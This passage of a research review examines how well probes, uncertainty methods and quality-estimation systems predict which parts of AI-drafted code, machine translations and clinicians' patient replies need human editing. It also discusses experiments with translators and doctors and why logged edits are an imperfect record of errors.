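Token probabilities did worst, which is consistent with their failure to help programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. After rescaling, their calibration error was low (0.01), but only because almost every line received a probability close to the average.

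The small probe did well even though the model it used is far weaker than GPT-4o. So a developer could run it on an ordinary computer to check code from a commercial model whose hidden states are private. Both probes did even better on code by Qwen2.5-Coder, with skill scores of 0.31 and 0.33 after rescaling, possibly because that model's mistakes were more frequent and more obvious.

These results leave out many of the hardest cases. GPT-4o failed 953 problems, and Gros and Devanbu dropped the 407 that had neither a successful repair nor a correct solution to compare with. Among the remaining problems, the repairs to GPT-4o's failed solutions on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, changed 46% of the tokens on average. When that much of the code needs to change, a programmer may do better to start again than to follow marks.

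### Unfamiliar code and ordinary text

The probes learned from problems similar to those in the test. To see how they would do on unfamiliar code, Gros and Devanbu trained them on three of their four problem collections and tested them on the one left out. The most realistic collection, RepoCod, contains functions from popular GitHub projects. On GPT-4o's code for it, the small probe's skill score was 0.06, or 0.08 after rescaling. On the simple exercises in HumanEval+, the score was −0.47, and rescaling raised it only to zero, which is no better than always predicting the average.

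Resampling needs no such training, and it did best on RepoCod, with a skill score of 0.19 after rescaling. By contrast, GPT-4o's stated confidence worked very well on HumanEval+ (0.37 without rescaling) but badly on RepoCod (−0.98, or 0.03 after rescaling). A developer therefore can't choose a method from results on short exercises, and would need labelled examples from the kind of code that users write.

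Gros and Devanbu also tested whether a probe trained only on code could find errors in ordinary text. They used 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of right and wrong answers from several subjects. The small probe's AUROC was 0.72, but its probabilities were too high. Rescaling them with labelled answers from HaluBench gave a skill score of 0.07.

Surprisingly, some of the signal carries over from code to prose. This could be useful because tests make errors in code much easier to label. But the probe gave each answer a single score and did not mark the wrong words, so the experiment doesn't show that a system trained on code repairs could identify which sentence of a report needs correcting.

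### Finding faulty lines in newer models' code

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, applied a similar approach to newer models. He trained classifiers on the hidden states of Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B, using automatic repairs to label the faulty lines. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 for whole programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote for LiveCodeBench problems. For single lines, the AUROC was about 0.72 to 0.76 across the two models, depending on the method and which programs were included.

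When faulty lines are rare, most marked lines are false alarms, as with rare errors in prose. In one of Klassert's datasets, repairs changed only 1.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's lines, and the best F1 score was about 0.20 out of 1.

The results were more useful when the program was already known to be wrong and the classifier only had to rank its lines. For Qwen3-Coder, the best method put at least one faulty line in its top three in 81% of programs, compared with 59% for a random order. Random ordering did so well because the wrong programs often had many faulty lines. The gap was wider for GPT-OSS-20B (71% against 38%). Klassert therefore suggests a two-stage system that first estimates whether the whole program is wrong, then marks lines only in suspicious programs. This would put fewer marks on correct code, but it would miss every faulty line in a program that the first stage failed to flag.

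*Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification* (Rozanov, 2026) trained a model to locate faulty lines using the whole file as context. The model performed comparably to agents that reason at length about a bug, but it needed to generate only one token per file. Speed matters if a tool is to mark suspect lines while the programmer is still reading the code.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) deals with the first of Klassert's two stages, estimating whether a whole program is wrong. It combines three signals:

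- **Entropy:** the average of the five highest token entropies in the program. One wrong symbol can break a program, and an average over every token would hide it.
- **Agreement between plans:** how similar ten plans are when the model describes its solution in ordinary language. Two programs may look different but follow the same plan.
- **Tests:** the share of ten tests, written by the model itself, that the program passes.

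Across five models and four sets of problems, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. Entropy alone worked well for Qwen3-14B (0.728) but not for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (0.588). *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports less encouraging results for similar methods that need little compute. It compares five ways of estimating uncertainty and finds that estimates from a single pass through the model are only weakly related to whether the code is right.

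The tests contributed most to the combined score. With one model and one set of problems, removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing either of the other signals lowered it by less than 0.01. Programmers can verify code by running it, which isn't possible with ordinary text. A failed test also gives them a specific input and a wrong result to investigate, which a coloured token doesn't.

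But a test that a model writes can be wrong too, and programmers may not notice. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge generated assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

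The scores in *Code Is More Than Text* could help a programmer decide whether a program needs careful checking, but they don't show which parts to check. The paper does not measure calibration, and it leaves the effect on people to later work.

### Real edits and suggested edits

Vasconcelos and colleagues hoped that companies would train general edit models on records of how programmers change suggested code. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) provides a public collection of such records, with 53,614 pairs of code snippets from before and after an edit. They come from 1,141 developers who used an AI extension for a popular code editor. Of the saved edits, 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adapted details such as names, and 9% removed the suggestion.

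Developers usually kept a suggestion nearly whole or deleted it. They abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. Deleting a suggestion counts as an edit to every token in it, including the correct ones. A model trained on all these records might therefore learn mainly which suggestions people throw away, and little about which tokens need fixing in those they keep. Leaving deletions out of the training data could help, but there would then be fewer examples of badly wrong code. The records also omit errors that nobody noticed.

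Liang and colleagues tested whether models could predict the final code from the original suggestion and the developer's first edit. This was difficult even for large models such as GPT-5.2, which tended to change too much and often undid the developer's own edit. Training smaller models on the records made their predictions more similar to the real edits, but helped least with changes to what the code did, the most common kind of edit. The task is harder than an edit model's because the model has to write the new code as well as find the place to change, but easier in that the first edit gives a clue to what the developer wants.

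Coding assistants have begun to suggest the edit itself. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as predicting both the location and the content of a programmer's next edit from their recent ones. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a single model that completes code at the cursor and suggests edits nearby and farther away. Its developers consider making no suggestion the best response in some cases, because a correct edit can still be unwanted.

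Some participants complained that they saw a mark but did not know what to do about it. A suggested edit addresses that problem, but it also gives a second piece of generated code to the programmer, who can accept a wrong correction as easily as the original error.

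## Predicting how much editing a translation or other draft needs

Translation companies have dealt with this problem for much longer than software companies. They pay translators for post-editing, which means correcting a machine-made draft until it is fit for use, and their editing tools store both versions. Researchers therefore had large collections of real corrections long before LLMs existed. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) traces quality estimation back to at least 2004. This field aims to predict the quality of a machine translation, or find its errors, without a human translation to compare it with.

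### Counting edits

The usual measure of how much correction a draft needed is the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER):

**HTER** = edits ÷ words in the corrected text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a group of words. A program compares the two versions and looks for the smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the corrected text. Suppose a program translates a clinic's notice into English and a translator corrects it:

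- **Draft:** The clinic will shut at midnight on Friday, so patients should to collect their recipes before then or call pharmacy.
- **Corrected:** The clinic will close at noon on Friday, so patients should collect their prescriptions before then or call the pharmacy.

The translator replaced "shut", "midnight" and "recipes", deleted "to" and inserted "the". That makes five edits, and the corrected sentence has 20 words, so HTER is 5/20, or 0.25. A draft that needs no changes scores 0. The score can exceed 1 if the translator has to cut a lot of text.

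"Human-targeted" means that the draft is compared with a corrected version of itself. Even a perfect draft could share few words with an independent translation, which might begin "We're closing at 12 on Friday".

HTER gives every edit the same weight, even though "midnight" could leave a patient without medicine, the stray "to" is harmless, and "shut" was already correct. If "midnight" had been the only mistake, HTER would have been just 0.05.

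HTER also does not measure time or mental effort. Sarti and colleagues treat these as separate from the technical work of making changes. Researchers commonly measure time spent editing, use pauses to gauge mental effort, and count keystrokes to measure technical work. A translator who types a new word, deletes it and restores the old one makes many keystrokes, but the HTER is zero. It is also zero for a translator who spends five minutes confirming that a drug's name is right, although such checks catch errors.

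### How quality estimation works

A program can calculate HTER only after someone has corrected the draft, but a quality estimation system makes its prediction beforehand, using only the source text and the translation. A sentence-level system outputs one score, while a word-level system marks the words that are likely to be wrong, often with a severity. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian for "We don't speak Italian", translated by a program as "I don't speak Spanish!" A sentence-level system might score this translation 25%, and a word-level system should mark the wrong words.

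The training labels can come from post-editing. The system learns to predict a sentence's HTER, or which words a translator changed. In the clinic's notice, the labels would mark "shut", "midnight", "to" and "recipes" as wrong, along with the gap before "pharmacy".

Newer systems mostly learn from experts who look for errors instead of fixing them. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, the expert marks each error and records its type and severity. The translation loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The notice might lose 12 points, with five each for "midnight" and "recipes", one each for the two slips of grammar, and nothing for "shut". Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. The expert marks errors and their severity but not their type, then rates the whole translation from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

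Systems use these labels in different ways, and some don't need them:

- **Trained scoring models** read the source and the translation together. XCOMET-XXL, one of the most widely used, learned from expert annotations to predict both a score and the location of errors.
- **Uncertainty methods** use the translation model itself. One runs the model ten times over the finished translation, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and measures how much each token's log probability varies.
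- **LLMs** can do either task. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes two systems built on Google's Gemma 3. MetricX-25 predicts a score, and GemSpanEval writes a list of errors with their severity and category. If a short word such as "the" appears several times and only one is wrong, GemSpanEval also copies out the words around it to show which one it means. Other developers simply prompt a general model, such as OpenAI's o3, to judge the translation.

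The uncertainty method is surprisingly competitive. Sarti and colleagues tested how well several methods ranked words that human editors had changed above words they had left alone, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The uncertainty method, which measures variation across ten runs, scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for XCOMET-XXL and about 0.1 for ordinary token probabilities. Individual editors scored around 0.54 against the group's consensus, which included their own edits.

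Finding the exact errors remains difficult for LLMs too. Lavie and colleagues ran the 2025 contest for such systems at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, with 16 language pairs and texts selected to be hard to translate. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best systems for marking errors were all LLMs, with character-level F1 scores between 9% and 13%. Human annotators scored 47%, so people also disagree a good deal about which characters are wrong.

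The same contest asked systems to score whole segments, which are usually a sentence or a short paragraph. LLMs were best at judging which of two translation programs was better overall, but the top three methods for scoring single segments were older programs that compare the translation with a human one. These programs can't help decide whether a new translation needs editing, because there is usually no human translation to compare it with.

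### Sorting drafts by the work they need

Translation companies use sentence scores to decide how to handle each draft. A good draft can go to light editing, in which the translator corrects mistakes of meaning but not style. A weaker one goes to full editing, and a very poor one goes to a translator who starts again from the source.

The cut-off between editing and retranslating depends on how long each takes. Suppose a translator needs four minutes to translate a sentence from scratch, while editing takes one minute of reading plus six minutes multiplied by the HTER. A sentence with an HTER of 0.25 then takes 2.5 minutes to edit. The two options take equally long when 1 + 6 × HTER = 4, which gives an HTER of 0.5, so the company should retranslate any sentence with a higher predicted score. A prediction that leads to the wrong choice between the two mostly wastes time, since a person works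 on the sentence either way.

Skipping the editor is riskier. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) introduced a task in which systems identify the segments that contain no errors. If a system passed 800 of 1,000 sentences as error-free and 2% of those contained errors, 16 flawed sentences would reach readers without a translator seeing them. A company could estimate that number by having translators check a random sample of the sentences it planned to leave unedited.

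Word-level marks can also guide a program that corrects the translation automatically. In the 2025 contest, such programs could improve translations, but Lavie and colleagues found that the programs struggled to keep their changes small, even with information about the errors.

### An experiment with professional translators

Marks with low accuracy may still help a translator, who may need only a hint. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professionals, who corrected translations from English into Italian and Dutch or judged the results. The drafts came from NLLB, an open translation model that predates current LLMs. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, and the researchers chose documents likely to contain several errors each.

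Before the main experiment, three translators per language corrected the texts in their usual way. The researchers turned these edits into human-made marks, labelling a passage as a minor error if two of the three translators had changed it and as a major error if all three had. The edit model that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested on code used the same kind of consensus.

Another 12 translators per language then worked on the same texts. In each language, three saw no marks, three saw the human-made ones, three saw marks from XCOMET-XXL, and three saw marks based on the translation model's uncertainty. The researchers used a warm-up task to put one fast, one average and one slow translator in each group. Afterwards, six other translators per language looked for remaining errors in 148 segments. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no" or a wrong number.

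| | Draft | No marks | Human-made marks | XCOMET-XXL marks | Uncertainty marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian: share of text edited | | 5% | 12% | 16% | 13% |
| Italian: major errors left | 55 | 19 | 6 | 28 | 42 |
| Italian: minor errors left | 95 | 79 | 38 | 71 | 77 |
| Dutch: share of text edited | | 14% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Dutch: major errors left | 39 | 24 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| Dutch: minor errors left | 95 | 77 | 88 | 104 | 66 |
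| Both languages: planted errors fixed | | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

No kind of mark made translators consistently faster. Speed depended much more on the individual, and people who were fast in the warm-up stayed fast with any kind of mark or none. The effect of marks also varied with the subject of the text. Sarti and colleagues compared translators' work with marks to their own later work without them. On biomedical texts, two-thirds were slower with marks, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with marks, by up to three times. This may be because translators stop to check a marked medical term but can fix a clumsy phrase in a post in seconds.

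The effect of language on speed is less clear. Sarti and colleagues report that marks made the Italian translators significantly faster, but in their statistical model of editing time, the figures for Italian with marks are positive, which would normally indicate longer times.

Marks changed how much the Italian translators edited, but not how much the Dutch translators did. Italians who saw human-made marks changed 37% of the marked text, while those who saw no marks changed 18% of the same passages. The Dutch translators changed 26% with marks and 28% without. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. But each group had three people, so the Italians without marks may simply have been translators who tend to edit less.

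Better marks did not reliably produce better translations. In Italian, translations edited with human-made marks had by far the fewest errors, while those edited with automatic marks had more major errors than those edited without marks. In Dutch, human-made marks led to worse results than no marks, and uncertainty marks led to the best. Ratings of overall quality showed no notable differences between displays. Sarti and colleagues conclude that human-made marks brought limited gains over automatic ones, and that the effects depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. More accurate quality estimation may therefore not be enough to make marks useful.

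The planted errors are the best evidence in favour of marks, since all three kinds of marks raised the share of these errors that translators fixed by 16 to 19 percentage points. But some of that gain can't come from marks pointing to the errors. One planted error was a wrong acronym that the human-made marks did not cover in either language. None of the translators without marks fixed it, yet 58% of those with human-made marks did. Either marks made people more alert in general, or those groups happened to contain more careful translators. Three of the 13 planted errors were wrong acronyms in the same document, and leaving them out reduces the gain to between 8 and 13 points.

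Translators also did not always correct the errors that were marked. The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators left 40% of them in place. In one abstract, the researchers had turned "No significant differences were found" into its opposite. Half of the translators working without marks corrected it, compared with a third of those who saw it marked by the uncertainty method.

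The translators thought the marks, including the human-made ones, were fairly accurate but not useful. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most said the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which doesn't fit the results for Italian or the planted errors.

### Doctors' replies to patients

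Hospitals have begun to use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor or nurse then edits and sends. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, developed a way to estimate the amount of editing:

1. Divide a clinician's own reply to the message into sentences.
2. For each sentence, have a language model look for matching content in the LLM's draft. If there is none, the clinician would have to add it.
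3. Count any content in the draft that matched nothing as text the clinician would delete.

Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. On semi-synthetic messages based on real ones, the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 43% and a precision of 20%. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

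They also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated each clinician's reply as a draft for the other two. The score was 0.24, so a colleague's reply would have saved no more work than the LLM's. Since clinicians wrote all of these replies, many of the predicted edits must reflect differences in judgment and style rather than mistakes.

The method probably overestimates editing because the clinicians wrote their replies without seeing the draft. If they had edited it instead, they might have kept sentences they would never have written themselves. The method also requires the clinician's own reply, so a hospital could use it to choose between models but not to show a doctor which parts of a new draft to check.

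Marking words would also not show that a draft lacks questions, which is one of the most common problems. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians.

### Why logged edits are not a record of errors

If people accept wrong text, a model trained to predict their edits learns that such text needs no editing. It will then fail to mark the errors that readers are most likely to miss.

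Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, including one that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

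If a hospital recorded these edits, no error would have an edit probability above 35%, below the 67% needed for a mark in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in.

People also change text that was already right, as the translator did with "shut". Suppose reviewers work through 1,000 sentences, 40 of them wrong. They correct 35% of the wrong sentences and reword 10% of the correct ones for style:

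| | Edited | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong sentences | 14 | 26 |
| 960 correct sentences | 96 | 864 |

Only 14 of the 110 edited sentences (13%) contained an error, and the other 26 of the 40 wrong sentences would be labeled as fine in the log. The edits are still informative, because a wrong sentence is 3.5 times as likely to be edited as a correct one. But if an error is so plausible that only 5% of reviewers notice it, a model trained on this log would rank the sentence containing it as safer than an ordinary correct sentence.

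The drafts in a log may also be unrepresentative. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. Edits to those drafts reveal little about what was wrong with the rest, which people may have ignored because the drafts were bad or because they had no time to read them.

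Showing marks to users makes the log of their edits harder to interpret. In Sarti and colleagues' experiment, Italian translators edited passages about twice as often when those passages were marked. A model trained on such edits would partly learn to reproduce the previous model's marks.

### Separating corrections from other edits

Requiring several people to make the same edit, as Sarti and colleagues did for their human-made marks, excludes many edits that are matters of taste. If three reviewers in the example above worked independently, the chance that at least two would change a correct sentence would fall from 10% to 2.8%. But the chance that at least two would correct a wrong one would also fall, from 35% to 28%. The system would label about 38 sentences as wrong and be right about 11 of them, a much better ratio than 14 in 110, but it would miss 29 of the 40 errors.

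Another option is to ask people why they made an edit. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed notes and messages written by g-AMIE, an AI system that interviewed actors playing patients. The doctors recorded whether they had a clinically significant reason to change each part. For 55% of the messages to patients, they saw no such reason. The annotation guidelines in Sarti and colleagues' experiment had a similar category, "neutral", for text that was acceptable but that the expert would have phrased differently. These answers can be used to filter edits based on preference out of the training data, but they don't reveal errors that the reviewer overlooked.

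Developers of translation systems now prefer MQM and ESA labels to post-edits because expert annotators, unlike busy doctors, have no task other than finding mistakes. These labels are expensive, and the 47% score for human annotators suggests that one expert's marks are not a reliable standard. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that annotators find more errors when an AI system suggests some first, and that leaving out segments that appear error-free can cut the budget by 24%. With either shortcut, the labels could miss the same errors the AI misses, so a developer would need some annotations made without its help.

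Hospitals could have a program label the errors instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) starts from 246,588 message threads at Stanford Health Care, each with the LLM's draft and the reply the clinician sent. The researchers developed a list of error types and had a program look for them, so they did not have to treat every edit as a correction. Hospitals would need to check such labels against experts' judgments, since a program, like a doctor, can miss a wrong diagnosis.

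Tests remove the need for judgment when the right answer is known, as with Gros and Devanbu's code repairs. Most prose has no such tests, but a program can check some details. One of the errors that Sarti and colleagues planted was a wrong number, and two of the six translators who worked without marks failed to correct it. A program that compares the numbers in the source and the translation would catch this error if both texts use figures, without learning from anyone's edits.
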